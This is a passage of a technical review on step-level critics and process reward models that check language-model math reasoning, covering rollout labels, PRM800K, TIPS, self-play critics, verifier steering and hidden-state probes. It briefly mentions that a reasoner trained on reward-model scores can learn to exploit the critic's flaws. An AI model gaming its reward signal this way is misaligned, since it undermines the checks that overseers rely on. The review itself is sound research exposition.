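Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, directly measured how much a sentence in a reasoning trace affects the final answer. They ran 100 rollouts with the sentence in place and 100 from just before it, ignored those in which the model replaced the sentence with a similar one, and compared the two sets of final answers. In 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect than calculations.

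In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until in its thirteenth sentence it set out to convert the number to decimal first. The chance of reaching the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. Making the model answer immediately after each sentence missed this turning point, because the thirteenth sentence helped only once the model had done the conversion. A critic that scores correctness would also have had little to check, because the sentence began a method and gave no result.

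Bogdan and colleagues quantify a step's importance with KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Du and colleagues point out that it does not show whether a step helped or harmed, and that it can be large when a step merely replaces one wrong answer with another. *Thought Branches* (2025) adds that models often restate the content of a removed sentence later. If someone deleted Step 1 of the pens problem, the reasoner would probably work out the number of packs again, and the step would look unimportant even though the answer depends on it.

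### A critic that misses the mistake

A critic trained only on final outcomes can predict success well and still fail to locate errors. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO, which also trains a critic to predict the final reward from any point in the text.

The critic's predictions were good at the end of a solution. On 100 very hard problems, its calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual success rates, was 0.061, compared with 0.160 for GPT-5's stated confidence in its own answers.

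Within a solution, the critic's estimate fell when the reasoner reached a contradiction, started guessing or used up its token budget with little progress, but not at the earlier step that contained the mistake. It rose when the reasoner verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that led to it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with two traces and do not report how often it happened.

They attribute this to the critic's target, which is eventual success rather than the correctness of the current step. That cannot be the full explanation, because in the pens problem the true value falls at Step 3 itself, whether or not anyone has noticed the error. If a critic's estimate falls only later, either the critic missed the mistake at first or the mistake did little harm because the reasoner was likely to recover. Comparing rollouts from just before and just after the mistake would distinguish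 these cases. A critic that misses mistakes when they occur is of little use for stopping errors before later steps build on them.

A model can still learn something about individual steps from final outcomes. Wu and colleagues also had the reasoner state its confidence in each step of its final solution, and trained it so that the lowest confidence predicted whether the answer was right. To predict a wrong answer this way, the model has to give at least one step a low number. If the confidences were multiplied instead, it could predict a wrong answer without identifying the weak step, since ten steps at 80% each give a product of 11%.

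GPT-5 then judged which steps were correct. The chance that a correct step had higher confidence than an incorrect one was 79% with the minimum and 74% with the product, compared with 62% before training.

### Judging importance from the text

People and language models often judge a step by reading it. Du and colleagues tested whether a step's text shows how much the step matters. In one geometry solution, the model twice wondered, in very similar words, whether it had made a mistake. The first time, the probability of its final answer did not change. The second time, the model found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

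Du and colleagues had small Qwen3 models write ten solutions to each of 180 problems from six mathematics benchmarks. They ran 50 rollouts from every step and measured the share that ended in the same answer as the original solution, whether or not that answer was correct. They called a step consequential if it very probably changed this share by more than 0.1. To reduce noise, they pooled the rollouts from neighbouring steps where the share was stable. In simulations, this method detected about three quarters of the changes of size 0.2 and very rarely marked a step when nothing had changed.

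In the main test, only about 2% of steps were consequential. Four language models with up to 32 billion parameters rated the steps as judges. Du and colleagues also trained critics based on the same four models to predict the share of matching rollouts, and scored each step by the change in that prediction from one step to the next. Judges and critics saw the whole solution, including the text after the step being scored, which a critic would not have while the reasoner was still writing.

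The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the steps and about 0.02 for a random one. Because the rollouts are noisy, even a perfect critic could have reached only about 0.6. The best judge reached 0.065. The trained critics reached 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on solutions with a right answer.

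The difference was even clearer among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of these steps were consequential, close to the maximum possible given the noise, compared with 8% to 16% in right solutions. Part of the critics' success on wrong solutions may have been easy to achieve, because the decisive step often stated the final answer.

These figures are for progress towards whatever answer the model gave. The critics did worse on progress towards the correct answer, which is the quantity in the pens table, scoring 0.028 to 0.092. Most of the judges did no better than chance. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, had the lowest critic score, and one with 27 billion had the highest, so stronger models might extract more information from the text.

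The study does not show that critics cannot recognise false steps from the text. The critic that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels was moderately good at finding errors from the text alone. A reader can see that Step 3 is wrong by calculating the percentage, but how much the error matters depends on what the reasoner would write next, which the step itself may not indicate.

Progress may also be a less useful target for models that reason at length. When Du and colleagues switched on the thinking mode of the smallest Qwen3 model, the share of solutions in which success was more likely than not at every step rose from 24% to 61%. Only about 0.5% of steps in the thinking traces were consequential. Even a perfect progress critic would have given nearly all the other steps a score close to zero.

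## Separate models trained to score steps

The established alternative to a built-in critic is a separate process reward model (PRM). Developers usually make a PRM by taking a language model that is already good at mathematics and training it further on solutions with labelled steps.

### From a trace to a list of scores

An outcome reward model (ORM) reads a question q and a solution x and computes one probability, ORM(q, x), that the final answer is correct. A PRM computes a probability for every step, which *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes as

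pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

The score for Step 3 of the pens problem therefore depends on the question, Steps 1 and 2, and Step 3 itself.

A program splits the solution into steps, and the PRM processes them all in one pass, producing a score at the last token of each. The attention mask hides later tokens, so Step 4 cannot affect the score for Step 3, and the PRM can score a solution while the reasoner is still generating it.

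A language model normally ends in a layer that gives every possible next token a number, called a logit. Zhang and colleagues replaced this layer with a small "head" that turns the hidden state at the end of a step into a single score. Another option, which *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses, is to keep the layer and compare the logits of two tokens, "+" and "−":

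score = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

If the logits after Step 3 were 1 for "+" and 2 for "−", the score would be about 0.27.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −Σ [yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ)]

where rₜ is the score for step t and yₜ is its label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Suppose the PRM scores the first three steps of the pens trace at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. With labels of 1, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.051 + 0.105 + 0.357 = 0.513. If it had scored the wrong step at 0.90 instead, that step alone would have added 2.30.

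This sum omits step 4 because many developers train only on the steps up to and including the first error. A PRM trained this way never learns how to score a correct subtraction that starts from a wrong number, so its scores after an error are hard to interpret.

### Combining the step scores

To choose between whole solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. It can take the lowest score, multiply the scores together or use only the last one. The table gives invented scores for three solutions to the pens problem, as if from a critic that judges whether each step is correct. The highest number in each column is in bold.

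| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Original trace, answer $8 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 | **0.90** |
| B. Two long steps, answer $9 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.75 | **0.60** | 0.80 |
| C. Eight short steps, answer $9 | 0.85 each | **0.85** | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Each rule picks a different solution. The last-score rule picks the wrong answer because the subtraction in Step 4 is valid on its own. Multiplying the scores penalises longer solutions, so C barely beats A even though the critic detected no errors in C's steps.

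The best rule for combining step scores depends on what they measure. If they are independent probabilities that each step is correct, their product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. If they estimate value, multiplying them counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues argue that the last score is the natural choice in that case, because it already accounts for the whole solution. A critic that estimated value would give the last step of solution A a score of about 0.10, and A would rank last.

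Their own results are more mixed. When one critic trained on rollouts picked the best of eight solutions, ranking them by the last step's score gave 65.4% accuracy, and ranking them by the product of all the step scores gave 64.3%. But for three other critics trained on rollouts, the product or the minimum did better than the last score.

### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues compared training on final answers with training on steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). On grade-school problems, the two led to similar rates of wrong final answers, but using step labels, or something that approximated them, helped reduce errors in the reasoning.

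Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People rated steps as positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, so the PRM had missed at least one error. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in roughly this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

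The test was best-of-N selection, in which the reasoner writes N solutions and the critic keeps the one it scores highest. With 1,860 solutions per problem, each scored by the product of its step scores, the PRM chose a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Using the minimum step score instead made little difference (77.6%). The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

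Lightman and colleagues also tested the methods on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each. The process reward model reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for voting.

The outcome reward model had learned from a different and much larger set of solutions, so these results do not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller critics on identical sets of solutions, using the large PRM to supply the labels. Step labels still gave the best results at every dataset size, probably because a wrong final answer doesn't show where the error occurred, so the critic has to infer it.

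The PRM could pick out rare correct solutions. On one trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of the reasoner's attempts reached the right answer, and the PRM ranked a correct one first. But it missed some subtle errors. In a problem about two people exchanging coloured balls, the reasoner counted 5 favourable outcomes instead of 10, and the PRM scored the step as correct.

### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced them with hard labels from eight rollouts per step. A step counted as good if at least one rollout reached the correct answer. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

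With Llama 2 70B as the reasoner and 256 solutions per problem, the resulting PRM reached 44.5% on the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for voting. The advantage was smaller with DeepSeek-67B as the reasoner, where the PRM reached 47.0%, the outcome reward model 45.3% and voting 45.4%.

Rollouts take a lot of compute. With eight per step, a 20-step solution needs 160 continuations. According to *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* reduces this number by using binary search to find the first error. The search starts in the middle of the solution. If any continuation from there reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the later half. Otherwise, it moves to the earlier half. A 20-step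 solution then needs about five checks, or 40 continuations. But if the model recovers from a wrong step, the search moves past the error.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found several problems with rollout labels. They tested critics on ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. A critic has to locate that error or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which it finds the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepts. The harmonic mean stays low if either percentage is low, so a critic that finds 29% of the errors and accepts 88% of the correct solutions scores only 44.

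The critic trained on rollouts scored lower overall than the one trained on PRM800K, but it scored higher on the easier GSM8K problems (74.0 to 68.2). On Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8 to the other critic's 44.3. The rollouts probably mislabelled many steps. More data or harder training problems can't explain the PRM800K critic's advantage, because PRM800K's human labels covered less than a third as many solutions and came only from MATH.

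To remove bad labels, Zhang and colleagues had another language model check the same solutions and kept only the roughly 40% where its judgement and the rollout labels placed the error at the same step. A critic trained on this subset located errors far better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on the other model's judgements of the full set.

They also tried stricter rules for rollout labels, such as requiring half the continuations to succeed before a step counted as correct. Critics became worse as the threshold rose. Although the lenient rule passes many wrong steps, a strict rule rejects many correct ones on hard problems, because the model usually fails even after a correct step.

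PRMs also often scored the answer instead of the reasoning. Four published models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. When a solution had a correct answer but faulty reasoning, Math-Shepherd's PRM found the error in only 14% of cases. The largest PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on their filtered labels, with 72 billion parameters, found it in 58%. Developers who compare PRMs only by best-of-N accuracy can miss this weakness, because choosing a solution with a correct answer counts as a success even if its reasoning is faulty.

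Labels can also come from formal verification software. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work that trains step critics on such labels, but argues for checking steps directly with a program where possible, since a learned critic can be fooled. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns that a reasoner trained on PRM scores can learn to exploit the PRM's flaws.

### Critics that write out their checks

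A scoring head scores a step in a single pass through the network, while a generative verifier writes out a check first. Writing the check helps the verifier in the same way that writing out steps helps a model solve a problem. For Step 3 of the pens problem, it might write that a quarter of 12 is 3, and then label the step incorrect. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a format in which the model writes a rationale and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the final answer.

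GenPRM and ThinkPRM, which write out their checks, learned from checks written by reasoning models with around 32 billion parameters, according to Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. GenPRM's developers filtered the checks with rollouts, and ThinkPRM's developers used human step labels. On ProcessBench, the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scores 77.6 and the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scores 59.1. The 72-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues scores 78.3 without writing any checks, so writing them does not guarantee a better critic.

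Within a single model, though, writing out the reasoning before labeling steps helps a lot. Fan and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, judge steps without special training. It scored 63.8 when it reasoned first and 47.5 when it gave only the labels. The drawback is that reasoning makes responses much longer. After a round of training, they averaged about 1,800 tokens with reasoning and 48 without.

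### Step judgements from outcome rewards

Fan and colleagues propose Thinking-Induced Process Supervision (TIPS), a training method that needs no step labels. The critic reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 if not, regardless of how the critic labeled the steps.

For each solution, the critic writes several responses, and training makes every token in those with above-average rewards more likely, including the step labels. In the pens problem, the critic will probably receive the reward if it flags the wrong percentage, since it will then probably predict that the answer is wrong, but probably not if it accepts every step. Training thus favours careful checks of the steps, as long as they help to predict the outcome.

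Fan and colleagues support this with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R the critic's internal state before it writes. The left side is how much information the reasoning carries about the steps. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the outcome before the critic writes. The second depends on Pₑ, the error rate of the critic's predictions, and is small when that rate is low. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the step labels were known.

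If the first term is 0.9 bits, the error rate is 10% and the third term is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must carry at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.33 bits of information about the steps. This is a weak guarantee. Reasoning that established only that the answer was wrong would carry some information about the steps, because at least one of them is probably faulty, but it wouldn't show which.

With only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. The thinking version's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2. When the instruct model gave labels without reasoning, the same training improved its score by only 0.7 points. Two earlier methods that also use only outcome labels scored 45.3 and 41.5, even with 197,000 solutions.

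As the inequality allows, training can also improve a model's outcome predictions while making its step judgements worse. This happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose step judgements peaked early and then declined. A version of the model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest starting with models that already reason well, and stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses become shorter.

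Gains were smaller for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. The thinking model's accuracy at finding an agent's first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

Better error detection also did little to improve how well the model chose answers. When the thinking model picked the best of eight solutions, TIPS raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%, despite the 25-point gain on ProcessBench.

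### Training against planted errors

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a Self-Play Critic through a game between two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the "sneaky generator", rewrites a correct step so that it contains an error. The other, the critic, reads the solution up to that step and writes a short critique with a verdict. The critic earns +1 and the generator −1 if the critic catches the error, and the rewards are reversed if the critic misses it.

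The generator could win by making harmless changes, so each planted error must pass a test. A language model continues the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair enters the game only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. This makes it likely that the error is real, but it also excludes mistakes from which the model sometimes recovers, which a critic for a stronger reasoner may also need to detect.

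The game needs no human labels, but Chen and colleagues first trained both players on examples based on PRM800K. They tested the critic on single steps from ProcessBench, half of them correct and half wrong. Its accuracy rose from 70.8% before the game to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. These figures are not comparable with F1 scores, because a critic that guessed would get about 50%.

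The second round improved the critic only when the generator and critic were well matched. The improved generator fooled the improved critic 13.2% of the time, and training on those games reduced the critic's accuracy to 72.0%. Against the original critic, the improved generator won 32.5% of the time, and adding those games to the training data produced the final gain.

Chen and colleagues also used the critic during reasoning. Whenever the critic rejected a step, the reasoner rewrote it, up to five times. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the reasoner, this raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 78.0% to 83.0%. Majority voting over five solutions reached 82.0%.

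### How well critics find errors now

Fan and colleagues tested a range of critics on ProcessBench, which has four parts. The table shows each critic's F1 score on the easiest and hardest parts and its average over all four.

| Critic | Source of training labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PRM800K | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
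| ThinkPRM-14B | People and a larger model | 65.3 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | Rollouts and a larger model | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and another model | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None, prompt only | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | None, prompt only | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Outcomes only | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None, prompt only | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

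General-purpose models can match or beat most of the specialised PRMs without being trained as critics. o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length, scored highest. The table doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

Scores are much lower on harder problems. Hard2Verify uses solutions to problems from recent international competitions, in which people marked the first error. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports an F1 score of 30.4 for Qwen3-14B in thinking mode and 31.4 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B trained on 2.5 million evaluation examples, scores 41.5. It accepts 76.2% of correct solutions but locates the error in only 28.5% of wrong ones.

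Long reasoning traces are also difficult for these critics. Chen and colleagues also used DeltaBench, which contains traces from models such as DeepSeek-R1. The critic trained on PRM800K accepted 90.1% of the correct steps but caught only 26.8% of the wrong ones. The critic trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels caught 98.8% of the errors but accepted only 7.7% of the correct steps. Self-Play Critic was more balanced, accepting 68.2% of the correct steps and catching 52.8% of the errors, but the average of those two rates, 60.5%, is not far above chance.

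### Adjusting a critic's strictness

These results reflect both how well a critic can tell right steps from wrong ones and how readily it rejects a step. Zhou and colleagues studied this readiness to reject, which they call strictness, in generative verifiers.

Zhou and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-8B often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In one problem about bandages, the reasoner simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the verifier repeated the mistake instead of redoing the calculation. They suspected that the tendency to accept or reject a step was already present in the hidden state at the blank line just before the verifier began its check.

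To test this, they had the verifier check each of 500 wrong solutions 16 times. They kept the solutions for which some of the checks found the error and others accepted every step. They then averaged the hidden states at the blank line before the check of the wrong step, separately for checks that rejected it and checks that accepted it. The difference between the averages gave a direction, d, for greater strictness. Correct solutions gave a second direction, for greater leniency. While the verifier worked on new solutions, a program changed the hidden state h at every blank line to

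h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

where α sets the strength of the change and ‖h‖ is the length of the original vector, which the formula preserves.

The stricter direction reduced missed errors by up to 33.3%, and the more lenient one reduced false alarms by up to 56.5%. In the bandages problem, the stricter verifier redid the calculation and got the correct result, x + 59. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. Both percentages are the best results from a range of layers and strengths, for one model on the MATH part of ProcessBench, so typical gains would be smaller. The experiment shows that changing this hidden state changes the verdict, but not how accurately a probe could predict the verdict from the same state.

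Steering every check in the same direction creates a trade-off, since a stricter verifier also rejects more correct steps. Zhou and colleagues' full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a probe to estimate from the hidden states whether the solution is correct. The method makes the verifier stricter if the solution looks wrong and more lenient if it looks right. It doesn't change hidden states that already point far enough in the chosen direction.

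| Verifier | Test | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | Hard2Verify | 18.0% | 78.6% | 29.1 |
| With VerifySteer | Hard2Verify | 21.5% | 76.2% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | Hard2Verify | 28.5% | 76.2% | 41.5 |
| With VerifySteer | Hard2Verify | 37.3% | 81.0% | 51.1 |

On ProcessBench, VerifySteer raised the score of Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode from 69.9 to 72.3. A majority vote over four separate checks scored 72.2 but needed about four times as much computation.

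FARE-20B improved on both measures, which making it uniformly stricter or more lenient would not normally achieve. Some of the gain probably comes from the probe, which gives the verifier an additional assessment of the solution before it writes its first check.

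## Critics that share the reasoning model's own network

A separate process reward model has to read the whole trace, even though the reasoner has already computed hidden states for every token in it. A critic inside the reasoner's own network can reuse those states. The simplest kind is a small probe that reads them and leaves the reasoner unchanged. Other designs add weights that switch on only for checking, or train one model to write both the steps and the critiques. Some reasoning models seem to have an error signal already, which researchers can strengthen or weaken.

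### Probes on hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tested whether a reasoning model's hidden states indicate that an answer is correct. Models that reason at length often reach an answer, check it and try again, so one trace may contain several intermediate answers. The researchers split each trace into chunks at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to begin a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, then extracted the answer from each chunk and compared it with the correct one.

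The probe reads one vector per chunk, the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's final token. If e is this vector, the probability that the answer is right is

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights W and b. In many cases a linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in e, was among the best.

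The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes reached 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on the harder AIME competition and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Their probabilities were also fairly accurate, with calibration errors from 0.01 to 0.14 across six models and four datasets.

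In the pens problem, this probe would score the answer, $8, and give no separate score for Step 3. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that hidden states partway through a chunk also help predict whether the coming answer will be right. On MATH, accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk and 5 points lower near the end. Accuracy is a weak measure here because a probe that always predicted success would have scored about 77%, the share of this model's intermediate answers that were right.

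In Nelson and Narens's terms, this information was available for monitoring, but the reasoner made little use of it to control when it stopped. Stopping the reasoner at the first answer that the probe scored above 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

### Finding the step that ruins a trace

Predicting that an answer is wrong is easier than finding the step responsible. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran rollouts from many points in wrong traces by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They treated a trace as lost once its value fell to 0.1 or below and stayed there. By that definition, the pens trace is lost at Step 4, because its value after Step 3 is still 0.20. The step where a trace is lost may therefore come after the first error.

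A probe trained on final outcomes had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. A classifier can therefore match much of the probe's performance without access to the network.

The probe did worst on wrong traces that a single step had made unrecoverable, which are the failures that matter most to a step critic. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 81% of these traces at 0.5 or higher, compared with 47% of wrong traces that were still recoverable at the end. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong answer looks much like one that has settled on a right answer.

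Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the step where the trace was lost. They compared it with a rule that guessed a late step from the trace's length alone, since the median point of loss was 70% to 75% of the way through. A guess within two steps counted as correct. For the smaller model, the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs on the same 2,289 traces.

Averaging five probes beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the hidden states probably contain some information about the step. The labels were noisy because each came from only 4 to 16 rollouts, and the stored states did not always come from the end of the step. A better probe may be possible, but these results give little support for using a simple one to locate errors.

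### Reading every step boundary

Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, give the critic more input. Their hidden-state reward model takes the reasoner's hidden states at the end of every step and passes them through a small transformer. For the pens trace, it would receive four vectors, so it could in principle use the change between Step 2 and Step 3. It learns from the reasoner's own solutions, labelled only by whether the final answer is right.

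The critic has about 2 million parameters. Across four mathematics benchmarks, it matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoner and benchmark. It can be so small because the reasoner has already done most of the interpretation of the text.

The comparison is less impressive than the difference in size suggests, because a 55-million-parameter verifier is itself far smaller than PRMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The model also ranks whole solutions, so these results do not show whether it can identify a wrong step.

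### A token that reads the KV cache

Probes can use only what the chosen hidden states happen to contain. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, instead train the network to gather the information it needs. They add small matrices, R and S, to some of the reasoner's weight matrices W, so that an input x produces

z = (W + mRS)x

The gate m is 0 while the reasoner writes and 1 during a check. This way of adding weights, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), needs few new parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while R and S together contain 131,072 if their shared dimension, or rank, is 16.

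After the reasoner writes Step 3 of the pens problem, the program inserts a special token and opens the gate for that token alone. At each layer, the token's query attends to the cached keys and values of the question and Steps 1 to 3. A small network then turns the token's final hidden state into a score between 0 and 1. The check takes one forward pass for one token and leaves the reasoner's original weights unchanged.

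The cache gives the critic more detail than a single hidden state would, so the check can draw on both the 12 and the wrong 4. Zhuang and colleagues also tested a plain probe on the last layer, without the added weights or the cache, and it consistently did worse.

Training needs a target at every token. With only the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Zhuang and colleagues use a straight line from uncertainty to the outcome:

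cₜ = 0.5 + (y − 0.5)t/T

Here t is the token's position and T is the length of the trace. If the four steps of the pens trace were equally long, the targets at the end of each step would be 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The targets fall during Steps 1 and 2, which are sound, as well as at the error.

Over many traces, these misleading targets partly cancel out. If all traces had the same length, the best prediction would be 0.5 + (V − 0.5)t/T, where V is the value. With the earlier values for the pens problem, the score would fall from 0.70 after Step 2 to about 0.28 after Step 3, so the error could still stand out. But the formula keeps early scores close to 0.5 even when failure is certain, which makes it hard to compare scores from different points in a trace.

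The main test used AIME problems, with 128 solutions for each. The program discarded the lower-scoring half and weighted the remaining votes by score. The table compares this method with unweighted voting, with asking the reasoner whether each answer is correct, and with whichever of five separate reward models did best on each test.

| Reasoner and test | Majority voting | Asking the reasoner | Best separate model | One-Token Verification |
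|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 79.1% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 44.2% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 28.4% | 32.7% | 29.5% | 33.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 70.8% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B, AIME 2025 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 48.2% | 49.6% |

One-Token Verification ranked first every time, but each AIME test has only 30 problems, so even its largest gain over voting amounts to fewer than three problems. It had also been trained on the same reasoner's solutions to competition-style problems, while the separate models were used as released. Some of its advantage may come from this closer match rather than from access to the cache.

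The scores were less useful for picking a single solution. With Qwen3-4B, best-of-128 selection reached 73.4% on AIME 2024 and 53.9% on AIME 2025, both below majority voting. A separate process reward model from the Math-Shepherd project reached 66.5% on AIME 2025. These experiments measure how well the critic chooses answers, so they don't test whether its score falls at the right step.

### One model that reasons and criticises

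In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning model follows each of its own steps with a short critique and a verdict, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The critique stays in the context, so the model can use it when writing the next step.

The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It first learned the format from 5,056 of its own traces, to which GPT-5 had added critiques. Reinforcement learning then used three rewards:

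- The reasoning reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
- The critique reward is 1 if the verdict on the final answer agrees with the answer key.
- The format reward is the share of steps followed by a properly formatted critique.

None of these rewards checks the verdicts on intermediate steps. As with TIPS, the method relies on careful step checks to improve the verdict on the answer. The critique reward applies only to critique tokens. If it also applied to the reasoning, training might favour answers that are easy to judge, including obviously wrong ones.

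Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.2% to about 48.5%. Accuracy was almost the same when the trained model left out the critiques, so writing them did not help it reach the right answer. Rewarding right answers can improve a reasoning model without any critic, which may account for the whole gain.

The critique reward made the critic better at finding errors. The table shows its performance at three points in the experiment. GPT-5-mini judged the individual steps, and the final answers were checked against an answer key.

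| Training | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.3% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 11.4% |
| With reasoning and format rewards | 93.9% | 31.6% | 95.7% | 21.2% |
| With all three rewards | 85.1% | 57.3% | 89.8% | 42.6% |

The final critic still missed more than two fifths of the wrong steps, and more than half of the steps it flagged were correct. A reasoner that rewrote every flagged step would therefore often redo sound work. About 19% of the steps were wrong, so out of 1,000 steps, the critic would flag about 109 of the 190 wrong ones and 121 of the 810 correct ones. These figures are approximate because GPT-5-mini makes mistakes too. It agreed with the answer key on about 90% of final answers.

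Such a critic can still help choose between solutions. Xu and colleagues kept only the solutions whose final answers the model had accepted and took a majority vote among them. On AIME 2024, this beat ordinary voting by 2.2% to 32.0%, depending on the number of solutions.

Developers have also trained reasoners to check complete solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training that alternates between solving problems and judging the answers from the previous solving phase. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), starting a similar judging phase whenever progress stalled made training converge faster.

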